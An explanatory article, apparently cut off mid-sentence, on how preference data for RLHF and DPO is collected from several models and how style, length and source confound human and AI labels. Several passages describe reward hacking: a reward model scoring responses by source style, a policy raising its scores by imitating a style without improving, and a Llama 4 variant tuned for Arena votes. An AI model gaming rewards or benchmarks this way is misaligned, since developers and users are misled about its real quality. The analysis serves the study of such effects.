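# Collecting candidate responses from several AI models for human choice, and how their diversity affects preference data

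## What are candidate responses, and how does a choice between them train a model?

Preference data is a record of choices between responses from language models, the AI systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. For each entry, a person, or often another AI model, compared two or more responses to the same request and marked the best one. Developers then train models on these choices. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

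The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes preference training as one stage of a longer process. A new model has learned only to continue text, so developers first show it example answers until it responds to questions. Preference training then adjusts its style and other qualities that are hard to write down as rules. A newer kind of training rewards correct answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

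Comparisons are useful because judging answers is easier than writing them. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of his course that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves. For example, most people who read two poems about a goldfish will prefer one, even though there is no correct way to write such a poem.

### One prompt, two responses

Lambert's textbook prints two answers to the prompt "How can I improve my sleep quality?" Response A is a single sentence that recommends a fixed bedtime, no caffeine late in the day and a quiet, dark bedroom. Response B is much longer, with headings, a numbered list for tonight, bullet points for every day, a one-line rule to remember and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists. Suppose a person reads both and picks B.

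The user's question is the prompt, and each response is a candidate. A and B together form the candidate set, which is the group of responses one annotator compares for one prompt. A set can have more than two candidates. The candidate pool is all the models, settings and responses from which a developer draws such sets. The person who chooses is the annotator, and the recorded result, "B over A", is the preference label. An annotator may also rank several candidates or grade the strength of a preference. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that does not allow ties. Developers commonly reduce the grade to a winner and a loser before training.

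An AI judge is a language model that labels responses in place of a person. Human labels are expensive (Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000), and AI judges have become the norm in openly available data. Lambert notes that most popular datasets for direct training on preferences consist of a strong model's judgments of other models' outputs. These judgments have biases, such as the preference of GPT-4, an early and popular judge, for long responses and responses that resembled its own. Findings based on AI labels may therefore not hold for people. Outsiders do not know what mix of human and AI labels companies use for their latest models.

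### From a choice to a score

From one label a developer learns only that B beat A. To combine thousands of labels, developers need a common scale, and most of them get it from the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. The model assumes that each response has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of an annotator preferring B to A depends on the difference between the two scores:

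$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If B's score is 1 higher than A's, $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37 and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73, so B's predicted chance of winning is 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the prediction, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same 73% as scores of −3 and −4.

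This is a rough assumption about people. In his lecture, Lambert lists several reasons to doubt it. Preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on how someone frames the question, and can be circular (A over B, B over C and C over A), which no set of scores can reproduce. In his textbook, he still calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well. Both of the common ways to train on a label are based on this formula.

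### Training through a reward model

The older method starts with a separate model, called the reward model. To build it, a developer takes a language model, usually a copy of the one that already answers questions, and adds a small final layer that outputs a single number, or score, for a prompt and a response. These scores are meaningless before training. For each label, the training software uses the current scores to compute the Bradley-Terry probability of the annotator's actual choice, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability.

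In the sleep example, a reward model that scores B one point above A incurs a penalty of 0.31. If it scores A one point above B, the penalty is 1.31. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the penalty, which raises B's score relative to A's. The push is almost three times as strong when the model wrongly scores A higher. After training on enough labels, the reward model can score responses that no annotator has seen.

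The developer then trains the policy, the language model being improved. The policy produces responses to a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and because the policy could otherwise collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a poorly trained reward model can greatly affect what the policy learns.

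### Training the policy directly

Rafailov and colleagues proposed a shorter route, direct preference optimization or DPO, which uses the same labels and no separate reward model. They started from the reinforcement learning problem just described: get the highest score, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The best possible policy for that problem has a known mathematical form. Rearranged, it gives the score of a response, here B, in terms of the policy itself:

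$$r_B = \beta \left( \log \pi(B) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(B) + \log Z \right)$$

Here $\pi(B)$ is the probability that the policy answers the prompt with B, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)$ is the same probability for the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The term $Z$ is very hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. A and B answer the same prompt, so $Z$ cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. The two models already supply the remaining probabilities, so a developer can train the policy on labels with the same kind of penalty used with a reward model.

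A response's score is now a measure of how much more probable the policy makes it than the reference model does. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a lead of one point for B means that the odds of B against A are about 22,000 times what they were under the reference model. A language model builds a response out of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A change of about 5% per token over 200 tokens is therefore enough to produce a factor this large.

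For the sleep question, a DPO update is meant to raise B's probability and lower A's, and it pushes harder when the policy currently ranks the two in the wrong order. In *Lecture 6* of the same course, Lambert warns that the loss depends only on the margin between the two, so it can improve even when B's probability falls, as long as A's falls faster. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to responses that don't appear in the data.

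### Where two different responses come from

The simplest way to get a pair of responses is to give one model the same prompt twice. Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* that a language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens and builds its response one token at a time. Software usually picks each token by a weighted random draw, and one different draw near the beginning can change the rest of the response. In the standard procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, both candidates come from the same model in this way.

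A developer can make such pairs more or less alike by changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. At a low temperature, the model gives nearly the same response every time. Raising the temperature makes it pick improbable tokens more often, so the responses differ more and, past some point, contain more mistakes.

Changing the instructions creates a more deliberate contrast between responses. Lambert asked GPT-4.5 for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g, and then for a goldfish poem without that rule. When both poems are treated as responses to the prompt with the rule, the one that follows it is the obvious winner, and a program can assign the label.

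Candidates can also come from two versions of one model. Lambert includes a screenshot of ChatGPT showing him responses from two test versions side by side, and their content was very similar. Responses from unrelated models tend to differ more visibly. In February 2025, he asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o for a poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem was in regular rhyming couplets, and the other was in looser lines that played on the fish's three-second memory.

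These choices determine whether the data are on-policy, meaning that the candidates come from the policy or a close version of it, or off-policy, meaning that other models wrote them. In the stricter sense used in reinforcement learning, the data for each update must come from the policy as it is at that point, so a stored dataset is no longer on-policy after the first update. Lambert explains that people who work with preference data use the term more loosely, for candidates from the current family of models.

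Both routes can use off-policy labels, and DPO users often prefer to reuse a public dataset rather than collect a new one. When the model that wrote the candidates is not available as the reference model, Rafailov and colleagues first train a reference model to imitate the preferred responses, so that it at least resembles the source of the data. Lambert suspects that off-policy candidates are one of the main reasons DPO performed slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several comparisons.

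### Better than the alternative, and possibly wrong

The annotator who chose B compared it only with A and might have preferred a third response to both. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often not correct in an absolute sense, only clearer, safer, more helpful or less incorrect than the alternatives, and that every candidate in a set may be wrong.

The Bradley-Terry formula has the same limit because it uses only the difference between two responses' scores. Two excellent responses one point apart and two terrible responses one point apart produce identical predictions, and a label on either pair trains the model in the same way. For example, someone who asks for 17 times 24 and gets the candidates 410 and 4,080 can sensibly prefer 410, even though the right answer is 408.

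A label that compares two incorrect answers can still be useful. *Varying Shades of Wrong* (2024) proposed training on such pairs alone. Language models judge which answer is less wrong, and DPO then trains a model on those judgments, with the aim of making its errors fewer and milder. The method is meant for cases where no correct response is available. A developer who has one can include it in the candidate set, and the label then also carries information about what is right.

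### Quality gap and variety

Two candidates can differ in ways that affect training very differently. If a response C repeated response A to the sleep question almost word for word but recommended a strong coffee at bedtime, the two would look alike, but A would plainly be better advice. This difference is a quality gap, meaning that one candidate is better than the other under a stated measure, here the soundness of the advice.

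A and B both give sound advice. B is longer, more structured and more detailed, but whether that makes it better depends on the reader. Someone lying awake at three in the morning may want A's single sentence, but B's list may be more useful to someone who plans to change their habits. This is variety, meaning a difference in wording, content, style or values rather than in quality. Responses can also vary in tone. Lambert's textbook compares two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation, a blunt one (practise, sleep, stop overthinking) and a warm one that begins with sympathy. Both give much of the same practical advice.

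Whether a difference between responses is one of quality or taste depends on the measure. If a developer defines quality as completeness, B is much better than A, even if the difference first looked like a matter of taste. Real pairs usually mix both kinds of difference, sometimes by accident. Lambert remarks, for example, that the goldfish poem he obtained without the letter-g rule was also the weaker poem. A label on that pair cannot separate obedience to the rule from poetic merit, because a reward model has to combine correctness, tone, length and everything else into one number.

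Combining annotators' choices into one score per candidate loses information. If annotators split evenly between two candidates, the Bradley-Terry model gives both the same score, whether the two are near-duplicates that everybody values almost equally or half the annotators strongly prefer the short answer and the other half the long one.

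## How are responses from several models collected and shown to people?

A team that wants people to compare several models first decides which models to include. For each prompt, it selects some of them, generates their responses, hides which model wrote each one, arranges the responses on a screen and records the annotator's judgment. The conversation may then continue. Some teams also change the set of models every few weeks. A mistake at any of these steps can make a response win or lose for reasons unrelated to its text.

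### Choosing the pool

Developers training their own model often collect candidate responses from versions of it. For its Llama 2 family of language models, Meta took two responses to each prompt from two variants of the model and varied the temperature to make the responses as diverse as possible (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). Meta wanted its reward model to learn what people prefer among Llama 2's own responses, so it had less use for other companies' models.

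For the next generation, Meta made the variants more different. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes several models trained on different data mixes and with different recipes, some of them stronger at particular tasks. To get a programming specialist, Meta split off a copy of the main model during its initial training and trained the copy on another trillion tokens, more than 85% of them code. It built a similar specialist for languages other than English. This extra training was expensive, but it gave annotators better responses to compare in those areas.

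Researchers who build public datasets mostly use models that other organisations trained. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) assembled 21 models in October 2023 for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, a dataset about how preferences differ between people and cultures. Twelve were commercial, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and nine were openly available. Some of the models had learned to follow single instructions but not to hold a conversation, so the pool was uneven.

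Licences can limit which models go into a pool. NVIDIA wanted human preference data that any business could use, so Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, chose 17 models that were popular in August 2024 and had suitable terms. They needed a contract with Mistral to include two of its models. None of the 17 came from OpenAI or Anthropic. They ranged from 2 billion to 340 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size).

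A pool can also be small. The Indonesian-language dataset *INDOPREF* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) used five models: GPT-4o, its smaller version GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and two open models with 8 billion parameters each.

Teams that use AI judges can afford more labels, and they often build their pools with more attention to statistics. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used 17 models, including several sizes of the same model, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so that one style of writing would appear at several levels of quality. This was meant to keep a reward model from learning to reward neat formatting, which could happen if every neatly formatted response came from a strong model. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which generates preference data in Chinese, used the most models, 65.

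### Drawing models for a prompt

The simplest way to choose which models respond is to draw them at random. In PRISM, the software sent a participant's opening message to four of the 21 models. UltraFeedback drew four of its 17 models for each prompt, and HelpSteer3-Preference paired two different models.

A larger pool of models leaves fewer labels for each pair. When four models are drawn from 21, any given pair appears together in one conversation out of 35, or about 230 of PRISM's 8,011 conversations. For UltraFeedback, which has almost 64,000 prompts judged by GPT-4, the same calculation gives about 2,800 prompts per pair. A team paying human annotators can therefore cover many models or compare each pair often, but rarely both.

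A platform that picks models at random can give some a higher chance of appearing than others. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website where anyone can compare two anonymous models, picks both models itself. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that Arena changes each model's chance of appearing as models join and leave the site.

Four models drawn at random may also well give nearly the same answer. Jin and colleagues tried to prevent this by having all 65 models answer every prompt and then selecting five of the responses. The software turned each response into a list of numbers that represents its content, sorted the 65 responses into five groups of similar ones, and kept the response closest to the centre of each group. In the group containing GPT-4's response, it always kept that response, so that each set would have at least one good candidate. Selecting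 five responses reduced the number of possible pairs per prompt from 2,080 to ten.

This procedure is wasteful because it generates about 1.8 million responses for the 27,715 prompts in the final dataset and discards more than nine in ten. It also gives GPT-4 too many roles, since GPT-4 wrote those prompts, supplied one of the five candidates each time and provided the labels that went into the dataset. UltraFeedback has a milder form of this problem, because GPT-4 is both in the pool and judging it, and is known to prefer responses like its own.

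Jin and colleagues checked the AI labels against three doctoral students on 300 pairs. Each student agreed with GPT-4 more often (79% to 89% of the time) than with either of the other students (77% to 80%). That is reassuring about the labels in general, but an overall figure can't show whether GPT-4 was too generous on the pairs that contained its own response.

### Generating the responses

Generation settings determine how much of the difference between candidate responses comes from the models themselves. Kirk and colleagues mostly kept each developer's recommended temperature, but where the default was zero, they raised it to 1 so that repeated responses would differ.

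The PRISM researchers also wanted to keep length from affecting the ratings, so they instructed every model to answer in about 50 words. Some models exceeded the limit and had their answers cut off in the middle, which participants noticed. Anthropic's Claude 2 once mentioned its word limit in an answer about the Roman Empire, although it had been instructed not to. Because of the limit, PRISM contains little evidence about how people would choose between a short answer and a long one, such as the two replies about sleep in the previous section.

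Cui and colleagues instead used instructions to create differences. Before each response, the software added a randomly chosen principle that stressed, for example, honesty or helpfulness. The candidates became more varied, but two of them could now differ because of the model, the principle or both. This ambiguity matters to anyone who later uses the data to find out which model people or judges prefer, but it hardly matters for training a reward model, which receives only the text.

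Models also work at different speeds, and a live annotator has to wait for the slowest. PRISM dropped any model that failed or took longer than 30 seconds and did not replace it, so some participants saw fewer than four responses. The dataset's published totals imply that about 2,000 of a possible 32,000 first-turn responses, or 6%, are missing for this reason. Slow and overloaded models therefore appear less often than they should, and a slow model's remaining responses may come disproportionately from prompts it could answer quickly.

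When responses are collected in advance, annotators don't have to wait for models to generate them. NVIDIA took its prompts from logs of real conversations with chatbots and generated both responses before any annotator saw them. The drawback is that annotators judge answers to someone else's question and have to guess what that person wanted.

### Hiding the sources

If people can see that one response comes from a famous model, their choice may reflect its reputation. Arena therefore labels the two models "A" and "B" and reveals their names only after the vote. Wiyono and colleagues removed the model names from IndoPref's five responses before showing them to annotators.

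Hiding models' names is easier than removing other clues that distinguish them. Many chatbots display their answers word by word as they produce them, but only some of the models in PRISM could do this. Participants could have used this difference to tell the models apart, so Kirk and colleagues turned the feature off and showed only finished responses. This made the wait feel longer and contributed to the need for a time limit.

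Response speed can affect which response people choose even when it doesn't reveal which model wrote it. Lambert notes that since the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, users may think a model less intelligent if it replies too fast. Showing all the responses at the same time removes this influence, but it also hides how fast each model is, and a real user might reasonably prefer a slightly worse answer that arrives immediately.

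Even when model names are hidden, people may be able to identify a model from its response. The text may contain the developer's name, and a regular user may recognise the model's headings, stock phrases or way of refusing a request. Arena shows the names after each vote, so frequent visitors get practice at recognising models. A team can filter out responses that contain a model's own name, but making all the candidates sound alike would remove some of the variety the team wanted people to judge.

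### Randomising the order

People may favour the response they read first or last. A team can control for this by showing the responses in random order, as Wiyono and colleagues did in IndoPref.

When it is unclear how responses were ordered, a preference for one position is hard to interpret. In an earlier NVIDIA dataset, described in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found that annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They suggest that annotators may have favoured the response they had read most recently, or that the stronger models' responses may have appeared second more often. The annotators had also rated each response separately for helpfulness, and those ratings lean towards the second response by about as much. The ratings don't show which explanation is right, because the same people gave them with both responses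 in view.

Proper randomisation would have distinguished between the two explanations. When every model is equally likely to appear in either position, the responses in both positions are equally good on average, so any remaining preference for one position must come from the annotators. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the average verdict is almost exactly neutral, at −0.003 on a scale from −3 (first response much better) to 3 (second much better). Verdicts lean slightly towards the first response on programming tasks and slightly towards the second on other tasks.

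Randomising the order of responses prevents it from favouring any particular model, but the order still influences people. A habit of choosing the second response will still decide some close comparisons, and those labels are noise. To remove the effect from each pair, a team has to show the pair in both orders, which doubles the cost and requires different annotators, or ones who don't remember the first showing.

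AI judges can easily score the same pair twice with the positions swapped, because they have no memory of the previous comparison. Swapping is also more important for AI judges than for people. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues cite 2023 research in which the position bias of GPT-4 and Claude as judges was between 25% and 75%, compared with a gap of 5 percentage points among their own annotators. Jin and colleagues had their AI judges score every pair in both orders and averaged the scores.

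### Recording the choice and its strength

The teams recorded verdicts in quite different ways.

| Dataset | Candidates seen together | Who judges | What they record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2 | People | A forced choice, with four strengths from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure" |
| Llama 3 | 2, sometimes with an edited third | People | A choice with four strengths, down to "marginally better" |
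| PRISM | Up to 4, then 2 | People | A position on a slider for each response |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2 | People | One of six graded preferences or "neither response is valid", with a written reason |
| IndoPref | 5 | People | Scores from 1 to 5 for relevance and fluency, and one favourite |
| Arena | 2 | People | A, B, tie or both bad |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | GPT-4 | Scores from 1 to 5 on four aspects, with reasons |
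| TaP | 2 | AI judges | Scores for each response on four aspects |

Projects disagree on whether to allow ties. NVIDIA left the option out of both HelpSteer datasets. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues wanted to discourage noncommittal answers and make people look closely at small differences. The risk is that people who see no difference have to invent one. Arena lets visitors call a tie or reject both responses.

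Kirk and colleagues chose a slider running from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored its position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show the number, so that people wouldn't anchor on their earlier scores. A slider captures how strongly someone feels, and researchers can always convert the scores into a ranking. But it takes more effort to use, and two people who like a response equally may score it differently. Scores clustered at 1 and 100, the ends of the slider, and at 50, where it started.

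Scoring candidates together may help an AI judge stay consistent. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored the four responses to each prompt together, and in a separate step gave each response an overall score on its own. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on each kind of score. On a set of human choices between answers to factual questions, the model trained on joint scores agreed with people 65.2% of the time, compared with 62.0% for the model trained on individual scores. The two models did about equally well on three other sets. The joint scores also rated four aspects of quality separately, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gain came from that or from scoring the responses together.

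After picking the better response, Llama 3's annotators could edit it or tell the model what to improve and let it try again. Some prompts therefore have three ranked candidates, with the edited response first, the original choice second and the rejected response last. Editing takes annotators longer than choosing, but it can produce a candidate better than any in the original pool.

How people's choices are processed also shapes the data. For each HelpSteer3-Preference pair, three to five people judged the responses independently. Wang and colleagues kept the three verdicts that agreed best, dropped the pair if those three were still far apart, and otherwise averaged them. In the earlier dataset, this kind of filtering raised a standard measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, from 0.49 to 0.84. Removing pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.88. These figures are partly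 a result of the filtering, so they don't show that people naturally agree this well.

Discarding pairs with strong disagreement removes careless labels, but it also removes pairs on which careful people have different tastes. Wang and colleagues explain that such disagreement suggests either that annotators missed something or that the task was too subjective. Meta's rule for Llama 3 has a similar effect, because Meta trained only on pairs where the annotator called one response "better" or "significantly better" and discarded the closer calls.

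For Llama 2, Meta also excluded every safety comparison in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, on the assumption that people prefer safer responses. The remaining safety labels therefore include only human choices that fit this assumption.

The company that manages the annotators may affect how they judge responses. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators working through Scale AI mostly gave firm judgments, while those working through Translated, who handled the languages other than English, gave many more tentative ones. Wang and colleagues suspect differences in how the annotators were trained, but the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, with less difference between the responses.

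### Continuing the conversation

When a conversation continues past the first comparison, it usually builds on the response the person preferred. In PRISM, participants then compared two responses at each later turn, both from the model that had scored highest in the first comparison.

PRISM therefore contains two kinds of comparison. In the first turn, participants compared responses from different models. In later turns, they compared two randomly sampled responses from the same model, which were more alike in style and content and received closer scores. By the dataset's published totals, these later turns account for 56% of all rated responses, so treating PRISM simply as a dataset of choices between 21 models would misdescribe more than half of it. Scores also rise after the first turn, as one would expect when only the winning model continues.

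Llama 3's annotators compared responses at every turn, and Meta later split each conversation into separate training examples. NVIDIA's annotators judged responses only at the last turn. The conversations NVIDIA used came partly from old ChatGPT logs. To keep ChatGPT's text out of the dataset, Wang and colleagues had models from their own pool rewrite the chatbot's earlier turns. As a result, a user's follow-up question can refer to an answer that is no longer there.

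In live conversations, the same person normally has to write the prompts and judge the responses. Lambert raises a question, inspired by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, about whether different people should do these tasks. Someone who has just expressed an opinion may favor the response that flatters it, and a separate judge would have less reason to. But a separate judge can't easily keep a conversation going in real time. Live conversations also require the team to keep the models running for as long as annotators are working.

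### Refreshing the pool

Candidate responses stop being on-policy as the model being trained changes. Meta collected preference labels for Llama 2 in weekly batches, and before each round of training it gathered new comparisons using the latest versions of the model to keep the reward model accurate.

Llama 3 went through six rounds. As the models improved, Meta gave annotators harder prompts aimed at the remaining weaknesses. It trained the reward model on all the labels collected so far but used only the latest batches for DPO.

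Refreshing the pool takes a lot of organisation. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract with a data vendor as six weekly deliveries. The team spends the first weeks calibrating the instructions and will probably throw away much of the data from that period. By the fourth or fifth week, the labels should be visibly improving the model. A team that isn't ready by then still has to accept the remaining deliveries, even if it no longer trusts the models writing the candidates. Vendors may also schedule specialists in mathematics or programming weeks ahead, so the team can't simply postpone.

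Public datasets usually aren't updated after collection ends. The HelpSteer3-Preference model pool dates from August 2024 and PRISM's from October 2023, so neither includes the models people use in 2026.

### Comparing models and collecting training data

Arena's screen looks much like the ones paid annotators use, but the site was built to rank models. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, reported more than 240,000 votes and good agreement between the public and expert raters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported a total of over 3 million votes. The site converts votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model or with Elo, a similar system used in chess.

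A ranking gives each AI model a score based on thousands of votes on different prompts, so careless votes and unusual prompts tend to average out. A reward model has to score individual responses, and each pair of responses in its training data may have only one label. This is one reason teams collecting training data write long guidelines, screen their annotators and sometimes pay several people to judge the same pair.

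Ranking models and training a model call for different pools of responses. A ranking needs responses from rival models, and it works best when each model stays fixed while people vote on it. Training calls for on-policy responses, which are sampled from the model being trained, so the pool should change as that model does. A vote of "both are bad" is informative about the quality of the two models, but it gives a reward model no winner to learn from.

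Lambert notes that chat applications now show some users two responses and ask which is better, and that companies may use the answers to train future models or only to compare existing ones. Users generally can't tell how their answers will be used.

### What developers disclose

Lambert calls the collection of human preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent releases of human preferences connected to a model's development.

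Meta's accounts of Llama 2 and Llama 3 are unusually detailed, but they describe the pools of models in general terms. Meta says that the variants differed in their data and training, but not how often each pair was compared or how often each variant won. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a label reflects a better response or just a stronger model that kept appearing.

Some teams skip collection and use a reward model that someone else trained. They then inherit that developer's choice of pool, including any problems in how it was collected.

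## What is a person choosing between when the responses come from different models?

Suppose the two answers to the sleep question came from different models. An annotator might pick the longer response, B, for its extra advice, its headings and lists, or its suggestion to see a clinician. They might also assume that a longer answer is more careful. The label would be "B over A" whichever of these reasons led to the choice.

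More labels would solve this problem if the qualities varied independently, but a model's habits occur together. When the model that writes long answers also formats them heavily and gets more facts right, its responses repeatedly differ from another model's in all three ways at once. Statisticians call this confounding. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, state that avoiding it requires every combination of relevant features to have some chance of appearing in the data. If two features always occur together, no number of labels can separate their effects, and if they usually do, separating them takes a great many labels.

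The people who judge the responses can also introduce confounding. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask specialised questions, receive responses full of jargon and tend to like them. A reward model trained on their choices may learn to favour jargon for everybody. This can happen in PRISM and on Arena, where the same person writes the prompt and judges the responses. Assigning prompts to annotators at random removes the correlation between annotators' preferences and the prompts they judge.

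### How recognisable a model's responses are

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a response's text reveals which model wrote it. They collected 11,000 responses from each of five 2024 chat models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and DeepSeek, and trained a classifier to identify the source. It correctly identified 97.1% of responses not used in training, compared with 20% for guessing.

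Removing obvious clues to which model wrote a response made surprisingly little difference to the classifier's accuracy. With four smaller open models, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0% when the prompt asked for one paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when it asked for plain text. For the chat models, accuracy was still 91.4% after another model had paraphrased every response, and 73.1% when placeholders replaced every word and only the formatting remained. Summarising the responses removed more of the signal, but accuracy was still 58.1%.

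Hiding model names or setting a word limit, as PRISM did, therefore leaves most of the cues that identify a model in place. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), Arena strengthened its filter in July 2025 for votes where the user's prompt tries to extract the model's identity. These made up less than 4% of all votes. The filter can't catch a voter who recognises a model by its style. Sun and colleagues trained their classifier on thousands of examples, so their result doesn't show that people can identify models the same way. The cues matter more for the reward model, which is also a neural network trained on text and can pick them up.

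Two samples from one model are much harder to tell apart. When Sun and colleagues varied the sampling method, their classifier was right at most 59.6% of the time when distinguishing between any two methods, where guessing gives 50%. Word overlap averaged 0.66 between responses from the same model and 0.50 between responses from different models, on a scale where 1 is identical. A choice between two responses from the same model is less likely to depend on style, but their content may also differ little. If both recommend the same bedtime routine in slightly different words, the annotator still has to pick one or call a tie.

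### A reward model that learns only the source

Suppose models A and B each answer 1,000 prompts, and annotators prefer model A's response 750 times. A reward model could predict 75% of these choices just by recognising model A's style.

Training would reward it for doing so. If it gives every response by model A one score and every response by model B another, the penalty is smallest when the gap $d$ between the scores reproduces the win rate:

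$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}} = 0.75, \qquad d = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$$

At this gap, the average penalty is 0.56, down from 0.69 for a reward model that gives every pair a 50% chance. A developer who saw the penalty fall and the accuracy rise would reasonably think training was going well.

If the same reward model compares two responses by model A, it gives both the same score, so it picks the better one only half the time, by chance. This is close to its task in reinforcement learning, where it compares responses from a single policy. The 75% describes its performance on an easier task. If the policy can learn to imitate model A's style, its scores will also rise whether or not its answers improve.

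The obvious check is to test the reward model on same-model pairs and report the result separately. In a test set with equal numbers of cross-model and same-model pairs, the source-only reward model would score 62.5%, which looks mediocre but not clearly faulty. If the responses in the same-model pairs are near-duplicates, people's choices are close to random, and even an excellent reward model will score little better than 50%. Having a second annotator judge the same pairs shows how predictable those choices were.

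Another test uses pairs from models that did not appear in training. A source-only reward model has learned no score for models C and D, so it gives the higher score to whichever writes more like model A. The new models should therefore have unfamiliar styles. When Sun and colleagues left xAI's Grok out of training, their classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT, so Grok would be a poor unseen source for a reward model that had already learned ChatGPT's style.

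The 250 comparisons that model B won are also useful, and they need no new labels. The source-only reward model gets all of them wrong, so a reward model that gets many of them right, without losing accuracy on the other 750, must be using something else in the text. If a reward model gets most of them wrong, the reason is less clear, because some of these choices may have been careless and unpredictable.

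Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website that works much like Arena. Their statistical model used only which two models had responded and how much formatting each response contained, and it matched 63.5% of the votes it was fitted to. If a reward model were trained on these votes, its accuracy would be evidence that it had learned about content only if it were clearly higher than that.

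*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) shows a shortcut failing in this way in a small experiment, although the shortcut concerned the topic rather than the source model. The task was to pick the odd one out of five foods, four from one category and one from another, so the correct labels were known in advance. A reward model trained on one category, such as fruit, could succeed by preferring anything that wasn't fruit. On other categories, it often did no better than the 20% accuracy expected from guessing.

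### How length, formatting and tone affect votes

Human votes are strongly associated with response length. Scale AI, a data company, asks users of its chat application to compare their current model with another chosen at random. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), a response won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Users also tended to prefer responses that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that they associated the wait with deeper thinking, which fits Lambert's remark that a fast reply can make a model seem less intelligent.

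The French votes show how much of such a pattern can come from differences between models. When Zilinskas and colleagues ignored which model wrote each response, a response with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 29.1% higher odds of winning, enough to turn an even match into a 56% chance. Once they accounted for the models, the increase fell to 11.0%, or a 53% chance. For average sentence length, the increase in odds fell from 23.7% to 2.3%. Models that wrote longer sentences won more often, but almost entirely for reasons other than sentence length.

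A varied vocabulary had a more stable association with winning. Each standard deviation increase was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning after the same adjustments, although the association was much weaker between shorter answers (4.5%) than between longer ones (16.5%). Technical terms and topic-specific details also increase this measure, so a feature that a program counts as style may partly measure content. For this reason, Zilinskas and colleagues don't conclude that voters enjoy rich language.

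Length raises the same difficulty. An extra standard deviation of length went with 44.6% higher odds of being chosen in comparisons between relatively short answers, but only 6.3% higher odds between longer ones. This difference fits the idea that the extra text often supplied something a very short answer lacked. It is weaker evidence that people simply like long text, since that preference should have helped long answers too.

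The association between bold text and votes also depended on the length of the conversation. Bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of a vote after a single user message, but only 3.1% higher odds in longer conversations. The figures for vocabulary were much closer, at 16.2% and 13.7%. People may rely less on visible formatting once they have read more of what a model writes. But users decide whether to continue, so those who do may differ in other ways from those who stop.

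Tone also affects votes. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used an AI classifier to sort responses into five tones, then compared how often each tone won human votes. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative responses also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena attributes this to prompts such as "Roast me", where a harsh response follows the user's instructions.

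Developers can exploit such tastes. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on Arena. Arena said Meta should have made clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The version was one of the models that fell in the ranking after Arena adjusted for tone, emoji and formatting.

### What style control can correct

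Arena calls this adjustment style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group that started the site, introduced it by adding four measurements to the Bradley-Terry formula: the number of tokens, headings, lists and pieces of bold text. With one such feature, the formula becomes:

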